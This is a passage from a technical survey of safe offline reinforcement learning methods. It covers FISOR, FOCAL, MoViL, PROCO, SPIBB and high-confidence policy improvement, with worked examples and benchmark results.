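O-RAAC compensates for the lack of data by imitating the log, much as BCQ does. One network generates actions like those in the log, and another adjusts them slightly to improve the CVaR. The critic's quantiles account for the randomness of returns, and staying close to the log protects against errors caused by missing data. On simulated robots, O-RAAC achieved a better CVaR than methods that maximise average return. However, its policy cannot move far from the behaviour policy, which is a drawback when the behaviour policy took large risks.

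CODAC instead makes the critic pessimistic by applying the idea of conservative Q-learning to every quantile. In the analysis for finite problems, the penalty shifts all of an action's quantiles by the same amount, and lowers them more for actions that are rare in the log. This shift accounts for lack of data while leaving the spread to reflect randomness. In the example, A would keep its wide distribution almost unchanged, while C's narrow one would move towards worse outcomes. On two simulated navigation tasks, CODAC learned risk-averse policies using only logs from risk-neutral agents.

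Neither method has a separate cost budget, so the designer must express harm as lost reward. Limiting tail cost directly would require applying the same pessimism to a cost critic and adding a Lagrange multiplier, as WCSAC does online.

### What the log has to cover

The theory behind these methods depends on an assumption about coverage. Theorists often measure coverage for a policy $\pi$ by the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and the log visit the same state-action pair:

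$$\mathcal{C}^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)} .$$

If a policy takes an action 5 percent of the time and that action makes up 0.05 percent of the log, the ratio is at least 100. A log of 100,000 steps contains 50 examples of the action, compared with about 5,000 if the policy itself had generated the log. If the policy takes an action that is missing from the log, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

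The methods need different degrees of coverage. COptiDICE's derivation assumes that every state-action pair appears in the log. The O3SRL theorem needs good coverage only of the best policy. With that coverage, the offline learner's error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Chemingui and colleagues note that coverage doesn't depend on the reward, so rewriting the rewards for each new $\lambda$ leaves it unchanged. CPQ's error bound grows as the log's rarest relevant state becomes rarer. B2R's theorem on reward needs less coverage but gives a weaker guarantee. It shows only that, among whole recorded trajectories, the best one within budget is at least as good as the best one near the budget.

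Nobody can fully check the assumption from the log, because $d^\pi$ describes where a policy would go if it ran. Careful operators also avoid dangerous states, so even a large log often has the least data where underestimating the cost would do the most harm.

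## Learning from logs to avoid every violation

A budget on average cost permits disasters as long as they are rare. Setting the budget to zero to prevent them is difficult because a learned cost critic almost never outputs exactly zero. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, tested a near-zero threshold on a small navigation task, counting a state as safe if its predicted total cost was below 0.001. Small errors in the critic made large safe areas look unsafe.

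The FISOR method replaces the sum of costs with the worst violation still to come. This quantity is negative when the system can stay safe and positive when it cannot, so a small error in estimating it matters only near the boundary between the two.

### The worst violation to come

Let $h(s)$ be zero or negative if state $s$ is within the safety limits and positive if it is not. For a robot near an obstacle, $h$ could be the obstacle's radius minus the robot's distance from its centre. The reachability value and the set of feasible states are

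$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t) \;\text{ with } s_0 = s, \qquad \mathcal{S}_f^* = \{s : V_h^*(s) \le 0\}.$$

The name comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory used to find the states from which a controller can keep a system out of danger. The action value $Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the worst violation if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible.

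For the turbine, $h$ could be the amount by which the reward falls below the fatal threshold of −1. At fuel 0.7 and humming 4, the value is then at most −0.17, so the state is feasible. If humming is 5 instead, the value is positive and the state is infeasible (supercritical, in the 2008 terms).

### Running the update by hand

Without discounting, the value of an action is the larger of $h(s)$ and the value of the next state. Any constant above all values of $h$ also solves that equation, much as in the 2008 method. FISOR therefore uses a discounted update that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019:

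$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\{h(s),\, V_h(s')\}, \qquad V_h(s') = \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a').$$

This has only one solution, which approaches the true value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. DSRL logs record costs but not $h$, so Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to −1 in states without cost and to 25 in all others.

Consider a car that approaches a wall. In state A it can brake and end up parked, or drive on to state B. At B it is too close to stop, and it crashes on the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and all values starting at zero, the update gives:

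| Update | Crash | B | A, drive on | A, brake | Parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 25 | 22.40 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 25 | 22.40 | 20.06 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Limit | 25 | 22.40 | 20.06 | −1 | −1 |

For example, the second update for B is $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 25 = 22.4$. The effect of the crash moves back one state per update. Both A and B have $h = -1$, but only A is feasible, because only A has an action with a value of zero or less.

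Discounting limits how early the critic can recognise an infeasible state. A state $k$ steps before an unavoidable crash has the value $26\gamma^k - 1$, which becomes negative if the crash is far enough away. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that happens when the crash is more than 324 steps away. If the crash had $h = 1$ instead of 25, it would happen at more than 68 steps. The number 25 therefore affects this limit. Zheng and colleagues chose it because the method worked best when the average predicted value was near zero.

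Because $h$ takes only two values, the critic also cannot distinguish a minor collision from a severe one. An agent that minimises $26\gamma^k - 1$ delays the crash but does not make it less severe. Once the system is in violation, every action has the value 25, so an exact critic cannot help the agent choose actions that would end the violation.

### Estimating the safest logged action

The update needs the lowest value among the next actions. If the algorithm searched all possible actions, it would pick those whose danger the critic underestimates most, as with the ten untried actions and their costs. Reversed expectile regression avoids the search by fitting $V_h$ to the logged actions alone, with a lopsided squared error:

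$$L(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{u > 0\}\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s).$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, an action safer than the current estimate affects it nine times as much as an equally distant action that is more dangerous. The estimate therefore settles near the low end of the logged values. The estimate approaches the value of the safest logged action as $\tau$ approaches 1.

At $\tau = 0.9$ it can still be far from that value. Suppose half the logged actions in a state have the value −1 and half have 25. Their plain average is 12. The estimate settles where the two pulls balance,

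$$0.9 \times 0.5\,(V+1) = 0.1 \times 0.5\,(25 - V),$$

which gives $V = 1.6$. The state then counts as infeasible even though half the logged actions are perfectly safe. In this example the safe share would have to reach 74 percent before the estimate fell to zero. With $\tau = 0.99$, a share of 20 percent would be enough. A high $\tau$ depends more heavily on the lowest estimates, however, and some of these are low by mistake.

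Randomness causes the opposite error. The critic $Q_h$ averages over outcomes, so an action with a one-off 3 percent chance of a crash, and no danger otherwise, gets a value of about −0.23 at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the method accepts it. In a random environment, a rule against all violations therefore allows a single action of this kind with a crash risk of up to nearly 4 percent.

### FISOR's two objectives

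FISOR pursues reward in feasible states, using only actions that keep the system feasible, and tries to minimise the worst violation everywhere else. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) traces this split to RCRL, an online method from 2022. RCRL trains its policy and critics together, which Zheng and colleagues found unstable. FISOR first learns the critics from the log and then imitates the logged actions with the weights

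$$w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp(3A_r(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) \le 0,\\ 0 & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0 \text{ and } Q_h(s,a) > 0,\\ \exp(-5A_h(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0. \end{cases}$$

The advantage $A_r = Q_r - V_r$ measures how much more reward the action earns than the reference value for the state, and $A_h = Q_h - V_h$ is the equivalent for danger. The policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action over several steps. At run time it generates 16 actions, and the agent takes the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

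On 26 DSRL tasks, FISOR was the only one of seven methods to keep average cost within budget on every task. The budgets were 10 on Safety-Gymnasium and 5 on the other two suites. When Zheng and colleagues used an ordinary cost critic to find the feasible region, reward fell on all eight Bullet tasks, and cost on DroneRun rose from 0.55 to 5.12 times the budget. Dropping the objective for infeasible states raised cost on CarGoal1 from 0.83 to 4.00 times the budget. This increase is surprising if the agent cannot avoid a violation from those states. Probably many of them were recoverable, and the cautious estimate had misclassified them as infeasible.

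Staying within budget is much easier than avoiding every violation. FISOR's 0.83 on CarGoal1 corresponds to an average cost of 8.3 per episode. FISOR's average cost rounded to zero on only seven of the 26 tasks.

### FOCAL and the case against exponential weights

Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) present FOCAL in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. FOCAL keeps FISOR's reachability critics but changes how the policy learns from them.

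They object to FISOR's weights because errors in the advantage pass through an exponential. With the factor of 3 above, a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1/3 multiplies the weight by a random factor with a standard deviation of 2.2. Doubling the error's standard deviation raises the factor's to 54. A few actions with overestimated advantages can then dominate training. FOCAL instead moves each imitated action along the critic's slope. Keswani and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting variance that grows only in proportion to the variance of the critic's error.

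The theorem's comparison is somewhat unfair to FISOR because it assumes uncapped weights, while FISOR caps them at 100 in feasible states and 150 elsewhere. It also compares an exact formula for one method with an upper bound for the other, and nobody has measured the constants in that bound. The experiment is more relevant because it used FISOR's cap, but it covers only two tasks, AntVelocity and DroneCircle. On both, the version with exponential weights exceeded the cost budget at several points in training, and the version that follows the slope stayed below it.

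FOCAL sorts the logged transitions with two masks:

- A transition is feasible if $V_h(s) \le 0$ and $Q_h(s,a) \le 0$.
- A transition is infeasible if $V_h(s) > 0$ and $Q_h(s,a) > 0$.

The policy does not learn from the other actions. Some are dangerous actions in feasible states, which it should not copy. The rest are safe actions in supposedly infeasible states, which Keswani and colleagues treat as contradictions caused by errors in the critics.

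The expectile alone can produce such contradictions. In the state where half the logged actions had the value −1 and $V_h$ was 1.6, FOCAL would discard the safe half and train on the dangerous half. The damage may be small in practice, since contradictions made up less than 5 percent of transitions on AntVelocity, the only task where Keswani and colleagues counted them.

The policy is a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses a logged action $a$ into a short code $z$, and a decoder turns the state and the code back into an action $\hat a$. Training minimises

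$$\begin{aligned} \text{feasible:}\quad & \|a-\hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r\,Q_r(s,\hat a),\\ \text{infeasible:}\quad & \|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h\,Q_h(s,\hat a), \end{aligned}$$

plus a term that keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. The first part holds the action near the log, and the second moves it towards more reward or less danger. In a feasible state the best compromise is

$$\hat a = a + \frac{\lambda_r}{2}\,\nabla_{\hat a} Q_r(s,\hat a).$$

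With $\lambda_r = 0.1$ and a slope of 2, the action moves by 0.1. Each transition uses only one of the two critics, so nobody has to choose how to weight reward against danger. But the feasible branch has no danger term, so a large enough step towards reward can turn a safe logged action into an unsafe one.

At run time FOCAL filters the policy's proposals:

1. It sets the spread of the codes to $-V_h(s)$, but never below 0.1 or above 1, so that proposals vary less near the boundary.
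2. It draws 16 codes and decodes them into actions.
3. It keeps the actions with $Q_h \le 0$ and executes the one with the highest estimated reward.
4. If no action passes, it executes the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

The adjustable spread seems to help. On CarGoal1, fixed spreads of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 all exceeded the budget, with costs of 1.63, 1.36 and 1.43, while the adjustable spread had a cost of 0.80. The benefit doesn't seem to come simply from narrowing the spread, because the widest of the three fixed spreads was the safest on DroneRun. FOCAL is also much faster than FISOR because its decoder needs only one pass. FOCAL took 1.4 seconds to run a thousand steps of a simulated walking task, while FISOR took about 18.

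### The comparison on 26 tasks

Keswani and colleagues trained each method three times per task and tested every policy in 20 episodes, using FISOR's budgets. The table gives average normalised reward and then cost. LSPC (2025) uses the same kind of policy network as FOCAL but trains it with exponential weights.

| Method | Tasks within budget, of 26 | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
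|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 10 | 0.61, 3.65 | 0.63, 2.09 | 0.25, 1.45 |
| LSPC | 15 | 0.49, 1.29 | 0.43, 0.32 | 0.59, 1.22 |
| FISOR | 26 | 0.33, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.10 | 0.36, 0.25 |
| FOCAL | 26 | 0.47, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.17 | 0.35, 0.70 |

FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on the Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet suites. Over half of the Safety-Gymnasium gain came from Hopper alone, where reward rose from 0.14 to 0.83. The gain on Bullet was broader, with FOCAL earning more on seven of eight tasks. On MetaDrive, FOCAL earned slightly less reward than FISOR and had nearly three times the safety cost, so FISOR is the better choice there.

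Some average costs are within the budget even though at least one policy exceeded it. FOCAL's cost on CarGoal2 was 0.65, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three training runs. As with O3SRL on DroneRun, this spread means that one of the three policies exceeded the budget, here by a factor of about 1.9, while the other two incurred almost no cost. The same arithmetic shows that at least one FOCAL policy exceeded the budget on CarButton2 and on each of three driving tasks, and that at least one FISOR policy did so on CarGoal1 and on Walker2d.

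The test measures average cost, although both methods aim at safety in every state. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to guarantee safety in individual states. FOCAL's average cost rounded to zero on ten of the 26 tasks.

They also checked the danger critic directly by looking at every step that came before a violation in the same episode, on three tasks with violations. The critic had approved the action at 12.5 percent of these steps on CarCircle, 22.1 percent on AntCircle and 25.7 percent on DroneRun. Later actions are partly to blame, since a state may have been recoverable when the critic approved the action. The check found violations on CarCircle even though the main comparison lists that task's cost as 0.00.

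### Finding the boundary more exactly

Errors in $V_h$ matter most near zero, where they can change whether a state is classified as safe. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same discounted update for cars in extreme situations and weights each sample by $1/(|V_h| + \epsilon)$, so training concentrates on states where $V_h$ is near zero.

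Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the discounted value, arguing that its margins shrink as the horizon grows and that a value of zero does not exactly mark the boundary of the feasible set. Their method, MoViL, starts with all states that are safe now and repeatedly removes those from which no action leads to a remaining state. In the wall example, the first round removes state B but keeps state A, because braking from A leads to the parked state. In each round, a classifier learns from yes-or-no labels, so the signal from distant dangers does not weaken.

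MoViL keeps a state if at least an estimated 10 percent of the logged actions there lead to a state that is also kept. That is far more permissive than the 74 percent in the expectile example. For a simulated car near a round obstacle, Wang and Zhang computed the true feasible set numerically. FISOR classified no infeasible states as feasible, but it classified 5.5 percent of the feasible ones as infeasible. MoViL's rates for these two errors were 0.4 and 0.6 percent, respectively. Discounting alone could only have made FISOR too permissive, so its errors probably came from the expectile and from using the more pessimistic of two critics.

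MoViL's policy copies the best low-cost trajectories. If a classifier flags the proposed action, the agent takes whichever of ten similar actions has the lowest predicted cost. It stayed within a cost budget of 10 on all 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks, with an average reward of 0.56 on Bullet and 0.58 on MetaDrive.

Converted to raw cost per episode, MoViL's results average 0.4 on Bullet and 0.3 on MetaDrive, and FOCAL's about 0.8 and 3.5. MoViL therefore looks safer and seems to earn more reward, especially in driving. But nobody has compared the two directly, and results for the same method differ between papers. For example, FISOR's raw cost was about three times as high in Wang and Zhang's tests as in Keswani and colleagues', and it exceeded the budget on one task.

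A ban on all violations is too strict for applications that can tolerate a limited amount of harm. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends reachability to these applications with safe sets that depend on a cost budget. The method needs no Lagrange multiplier and matched or beat strong earlier methods on standard benchmarks and a real-world ship navigation task.

### Learning a filter for another controller

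A plant may already have a controller that its operators want to keep. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn only a safety filter from the log, which can correct the actions of any controller. They reverse the sign, so that a barrier function $B(x)$ is positive in feasible states. With $\ell(x)$ as the present safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, the barrier satisfies

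$$B(x_t) = \min\Big\{\ell(x_t),\ \max_{u} B(x_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

They discount this equation as FISOR does and replace the maximum with an expectile over logged transitions. At run time the filter works like the shields built on backup policies, but with a barrier and dynamics learned from data. It corrects the controller's proposal $u_{\text{ref}}$ by solving

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{ref}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla B(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) + \kappa(B(x)) \ge 0 .$$

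Here $f(x) + g(x)u$ is the rate at which the state changes, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the margin may shrink. Suppose $B = 0.2$, $\kappa(B) = B$, and the barrier changes at the rate $-0.5 + u$. The action must then be at least 0.3, so the filter raises a proposed action of 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves a proposed action of 0.4 unchanged.

Tayal and colleagues use the learned dynamics only in this last step. If they also used them to train the barrier, the model would have to predict the effects of actions missing from the log. They compared the options on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle, with a controller that imitated the log:

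| Method | Episodes without violation |
|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 48.9% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |
| Imitation with a barrier trained on learned dynamics | 94.6% |
| Imitation with V-OCBF | 98.3% |
| Imitation with V-OCBF and the true dynamics at run time | 99.5% |

V-OCBF also had the lowest violation rates on five simulated robots with speed limits. Its log for the vehicle came from 1,500 runs with random steering. These runs gave unusually good coverage, but collecting them on a real vehicle would be reckless.

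The safety proof covers a single step and assumes an exact barrier and exact derivatives. Nobody has formally verified the learned barrier, and the filter may relax its condition, at a penalty, when no available action satisfies it. The method also needs a hand-defined continuous margin $\ell$. Because it applies the expectile directly to observed outcomes, a lucky outcome can make a dangerous state look safe. This risk is one reason Tayal and colleagues use an expectile instead of the single best outcome.

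### Logs without violations

All these methods learn what is unsafe from recorded violations, or at least from a recorded safety margin. Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL with less of this information by training it on the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost, which still contained some violations. The resulting policies had no violations on any of the three tasks tested, but reward on Hopper fell from 0.83 to 0.27.

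A safety critic trained on a log with no violations accepts every action. Such logs are common because people intervene before something breaks. For example, an operator may stop a robot just before it hits an obstacle. The log then ends in a state that looks safe, even though the robot could no longer have stopped by itself.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, fill the gap with a description of the constraint in ordinary language. Their method, PROCO, prepares the data for an existing offline learner:

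1. A language model reads what the state variables mean and what counts as unsafe, and writes a cost function in code. Its instructions are to be stricter than the description, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe.
2. The algorithm checks this function on up to 100 unsafe examples, all of which it should flag. It also checks that the function flags a reasonable share of the safe log. If either check fails, the language model tries again.
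3. Several networks learn the system's dynamics from the log.
4. Starting from logged states, the algorithm simulates short runs with noisy actions and keeps those that reach a flagged state.
5. The danger critic learns from the log and the simulated runs, and for the latter it uses the most pessimistic of the dynamics networks. The policy still imitates only real actions.

The strict cost function allows a shorter simulation, so prediction errors have less time to build up. For example, if a robot cannot stop within ten steps of a wall, and the function already flags the last seven, the simulation has to run only three steps ahead.

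Xue and colleagues removed all violations from the logs of 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Imitating the remaining data still exceeded the cost budget of 10 on every task. FISOR did worse, with an average cost of 10.7 times the budget, because it optimized for reward with a critic that predicted no danger anywhere. With PROCO, FISOR stayed within budget on 15 tasks, and its average cost fell to 0.6 times the budget. PROCO also increased the number of tasks within budget from two to eight for LSPC and from one to twelve for another method, CAPS.

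Much of this safety came from the robot doing less. FISOR's average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and on several tasks the robot received almost no reward.

PROCO assumes that someone can put the constraint into words and that the recorded variables are enough to compute it. The language model must also translate the constraint correctly, and policies were less safe with DeepSeek R1 than with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Policies were also less safe when Xue and colleagues skipped the checks in the second step, so the main results still depend on a small number of known violations.

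The strongest assumption, which one of the theorems requires, is that the true dynamics lie within the range of the learned dynamics networks, even for states and actions the log does not cover. The test logs made this easier to satisfy because they came from agents that had often violated the limits. Xue and colleagues deleted the violations but kept much of the behaviour around them. A cautious operator's log lacks that behaviour too, so a turbine model trained on it might never learn that humming grows at high fuel settings.

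## Statistical tests before deployment

Researchers tested most of the offline policies described so far by running them in a simulator and counting violations. An engineer with only a log can't do that, and the first test run on a real machine may cause damage. Some statistical guarantees are available before the policy runs, but they are often narrower than the word "safe" suggests.

### Estimating a new policy's cost from old runs

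Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from runs that another policy produced. The classic method, importance weighting, counts each logged run more heavily if the new policy $\pi$ would have been more likely than the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ to produce it. For $n$ runs $\tau_i$ with total costs $C(\tau_i)$, the estimate is

$$\hat J_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,C(\tau_i), \qquad w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

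The machine responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it, so the transition probabilities cancel and the method needs no model of the machine.

Suppose a turbine's behaviour policy lowers or raises the fuel with equal probability at each step, and a new policy lowers it 70 percent of the time. Each lowering multiplies a run's weight by 1.4, and each raising multiplies it by 0.6. A two-step run has a cost of 10 if the fuel rises twice and 0 otherwise. A quarter of the logged runs have a cost of 10, so the average logged cost is 2.5. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.36, so the estimated average cost for the new policy is 0.9. This matches the true average, because the new policy raises the fuel twice in 9 percent of runs.

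The estimate is right on average at any horizon, but its variance grows exponentially. In this example the average squared weight is $1.16^H$, and dividing the number of runs by it gives a rough idea of how many runs from the new policy itself the log is worth:

| Steps per run | Average squared weight | What 10,000 logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | about 2,270 runs |
| 50 | 1,670 | about 6 runs |
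| 100 | 2.8 million | less than one run |

After 100 steps, a run with equal numbers of both actions has a weight of 0.00016. The average weight is still 1, because a few extremely rare runs have very large weights. A log that lacks those runs gives a cost estimate near zero, however dangerous the new policy is.

The method also needs the probability that the behaviour policy gave to each action it chose. Logs of human operators usually do not include this probability. A controller that always takes the same action in a given state gives every other action a probability of zero, so its log cannot support an estimate for a policy that acts differently.

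Later methods avoid the long product of importance weights. The error bound in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) depends on one-step weights and on how often each policy visits each state. These visit frequencies are similar to those that COptiDICE reweights. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) combines learned models of the environment with repeated resampling of the data. This needs far less data than importance weighting, but the confidence limits are only approximate.

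### High-confidence policy improvement

An estimate alone doesn't show how wrong it might be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore computed a lower confidence limit on a new policy's expected return. Let $X_i$ be the weighted return of run $i$, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They cut every $X_i$ off at a ceiling $c$, which can only lower the average, and subtract two margins for sampling error:

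$$\bar Y - s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}, \qquad Y_i = \min(X_i, c),$$

where $\bar Y$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $Y_i$. With 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the last margin is 0.09 for a ceiling of 10 but 0.86 for a ceiling of 100. Long runs need a high ceiling, since a low one cuts away most of their weighted return, and the limit then becomes useless.

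An engineer can apply the limit to cost by scoring each run on how far its cost falls below the maximum possible cost. If the data lacks high-weight runs, the policy then tends to look worse instead of better.

The same three researchers built a learning algorithm on this limit in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The user chooses a minimum performance $\rho_-$ and an acceptable error probability $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

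1. It sets aside four fifths of the logged runs for testing.
2. It uses the remaining fifth to find one candidate policy.
3. It computes the candidate's lower limit from the test runs.
4. It returns the candidate if the limit is at least $\rho_-$. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The search for a policy must not use the test runs, and only one candidate may be tested. If 20 inadequate policies each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64 percent of the time.

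Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The algorithm found improvements from 900 runs, or from 400 when it also limited how far the candidate could move from the initial policy. Replacing the strict statistical limit with a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the log, further reduced the number of runs needed, but the error rate can then exceed $\delta$.

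*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also tests a version that collects new runs with each approved policy and then searches for a better one. With the bootstrap, it could improve the policy after as few as 50 runs. The permitted rate of wrong approvals was 5 percent, but the actual rate was below 0.6 percent on Mountain Car and zero on a small grid and a marketing task based on real data. The guarantee weakens as rounds are repeated. In *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (2017), Thomas corrected the bound on the chance of approving at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted error rate per round, so the bound for ten rounds at 5 percent is 50 percent.

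The strict limit needs far more data on harder problems. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) found that the limit stayed near zero with small samples and could need about ten million runs to become tight.

### Keeping the old choice where data are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents SPIBB, a method that counts how often each action appears in the log in each state instead of weighting whole runs. If the count is below a threshold $N_\wedge$, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the behaviour policy. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those that meet the threshold.

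Suppose a behaviour policy holds the fuel in 60 percent of visits to a state, lowers it in 30 percent and raises it in 10 percent. After 100 visits, the log has about 60, 30 and 10 records of these actions. With a threshold of 20 records, the new policy still raises the fuel 10 percent of the time. The other 90 percent of the time, it either holds or lowers the fuel, whichever is better.

The rule protects the policy from rare actions that look good by luck. In a grid world with 25 squares, Laroche and colleagues repeated the learning on 100,000 random logs. An ordinary offline learner improved on the behaviour policy on average but quite often learned a catastrophic policy, because even large logs contained some actions only once or twice. With SPIBB, average performance over the worst 1 percent of runs was almost always at least as good as the behaviour policy's, except with very small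 logs and a low threshold.

But the rule also preserves rare actions that are bad. If raising the fuel damages the turbine, the new policy raises it as often as the behaviour policy did. A variant lets the new policy take poorly recorded actions less often than the behaviour policy, but never more often. This variant was usually safer in the experiments, but it has no proof of safety.

The theorem for the original rule bounds the loss relative to the behaviour policy by

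$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated improvement},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The grid has 25 states and 4 actions, the discount factor is 0.95, and no policy can earn more than 1. With $\delta = 0.05$ and the threshold of 20 used in one of the experiments, the first term is about 128, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Reducing this term to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million. The evidence for SPIBB at practical thresholds therefore comes from its experiments.

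Researchers have since relaxed some of the requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves bounds for cases where the behaviour policy must be estimated from the log, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the data needed. However, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke note in *Deep SPI* (2025) that existing guarantees still largely concern offline problems with small, finite tables of states and actions.

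### What "safe" means in these guarantees

In both methods, "safe" normally means no worse than the old policy, up to a stated error. If the old controller damages the turbine in 30 percent of runs, a new one that damages it just as often passes. A controller that causes more damage can also pass if performance is measured by reward alone and it generates more power.

In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) fix the second problem by requiring the new policy to be about as good as the old one on every signal separately, including each cost. They also explain how to guarantee a fixed limit on a cost. Suppose the old policy has a cost of 8, the new one has an estimated cost 4 lower, and the margin for error is 3. The method can guarantee a cost of at most 8 − 4 + 3 = 7. If the user asks for a limit of 5, it returns "no solution found".

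Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SPIBB does not guarantee actual safety and assumes the old policy is safe. They add a shield computed from the log. For each action, the shield computes the lowest probability, over all models consistent with the data, of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state. The policy may use only actions whose probability meets a set threshold.

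With $N$ records of an action, each estimated transition probability gets a margin of

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the error probability allowed for that one transition. At $\delta_T = 0.001$, 200 records give a margin of about 14 percentage points, so the shield may have to reject an action that has never caused harm. Shielded SPIBB usually did better than the unshielded version on four benchmarks, in both average and worst-case performance, and the gain was largest with little data. The user has to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The threshold also applies afresh in every state, without counting the risks the system has already taken.

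### Certifying the training data

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify the data a policy learns from. They consider cases where nobody can write a reliable cost function, but a person can say which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole run exceeded the safety limit. Their method selects safe-looking runs from the log, tests the selection, and then trains a policy to imitate those runs.

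The comparisons teach a network to assign a safety value $V(s)$ to each state. Its prediction that clip 1 is safer than clip 2 is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{1 safer than 2}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\sum_t V(s^2_t) - \sum_t V(s^1_t)\big)} .$$

For example, if the values in the two clips add up to 5 and 3, the predicted probability is 88 percent. Training uses 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips. Since only the sums matter, the value of a single state can be quite wrong. Many of these errors cancel over a long run, so the method scores each run by its average value.

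It then has to choose how many of the high-scoring runs to keep. It uses a procedure from *Learn then Test* (2021), which tests a series of settings on labelled data and keeps only those that pass. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that such guarantees hold however good or bad the underlying model is. A poor safety score thus makes a certificate harder to get without making the test invalid. The steps are:

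1. Draw 200 runs at random from the log and label each one according to whether it exceeded the cost budget.
2. Start with the 15 percent of runs that have the highest scores. Test the hypothesis that more than a fraction $\alpha = 0.25$ of them are unsafe.
3. If the labels reject this hypothesis at level $\delta = 0.1$, test the top 20 percent, then the top 25 percent, and so on up to 70 percent.
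4. Stop at the first failed test and certify the last selection that passed. If the very first test fails, issue no certificate and return a cautious selection marked as uncertified.
5. Train a policy to copy the actions in the selected runs.

For any one set of labels, the probability that the method certifies a selection with more than 25 percent unsafe runs is at most 10 percent. The order of the tests allows several of them to use the full 10 percent level, because the method can certify a bad selection only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens at most 10 percent of the time.

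### Working the test with 40 labels

Suppose that 40 of the 200 labelled runs score above the threshold. If exactly a quarter of the selected runs were unsafe, the labels would show ten unsafe runs on average. The test asks how likely such a selection is to produce as few as the $k$ unsafe runs actually observed. For a large log, this is

$$p = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{40}{j}\,0.25^{\,j}\,0.75^{\,40-j}.$$

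The selection passes with six unsafe runs, where $p$ is 9.6 percent, but fails with seven, where $p$ is 18.2 percent. Haroon and Fleming use the exact version for a finite log, which gives slightly different numbers.

A selection therefore needs a much lower rate of unsafe runs than the certificate states to pass reliably. Even if only 15 percent of its runs are unsafe, it fails this test 39 percent of the time. Most labels also fall below the threshold, where they don't help the test. On the four tasks that received a certificate, only 28 to 42 of the 200 labels were above the threshold.

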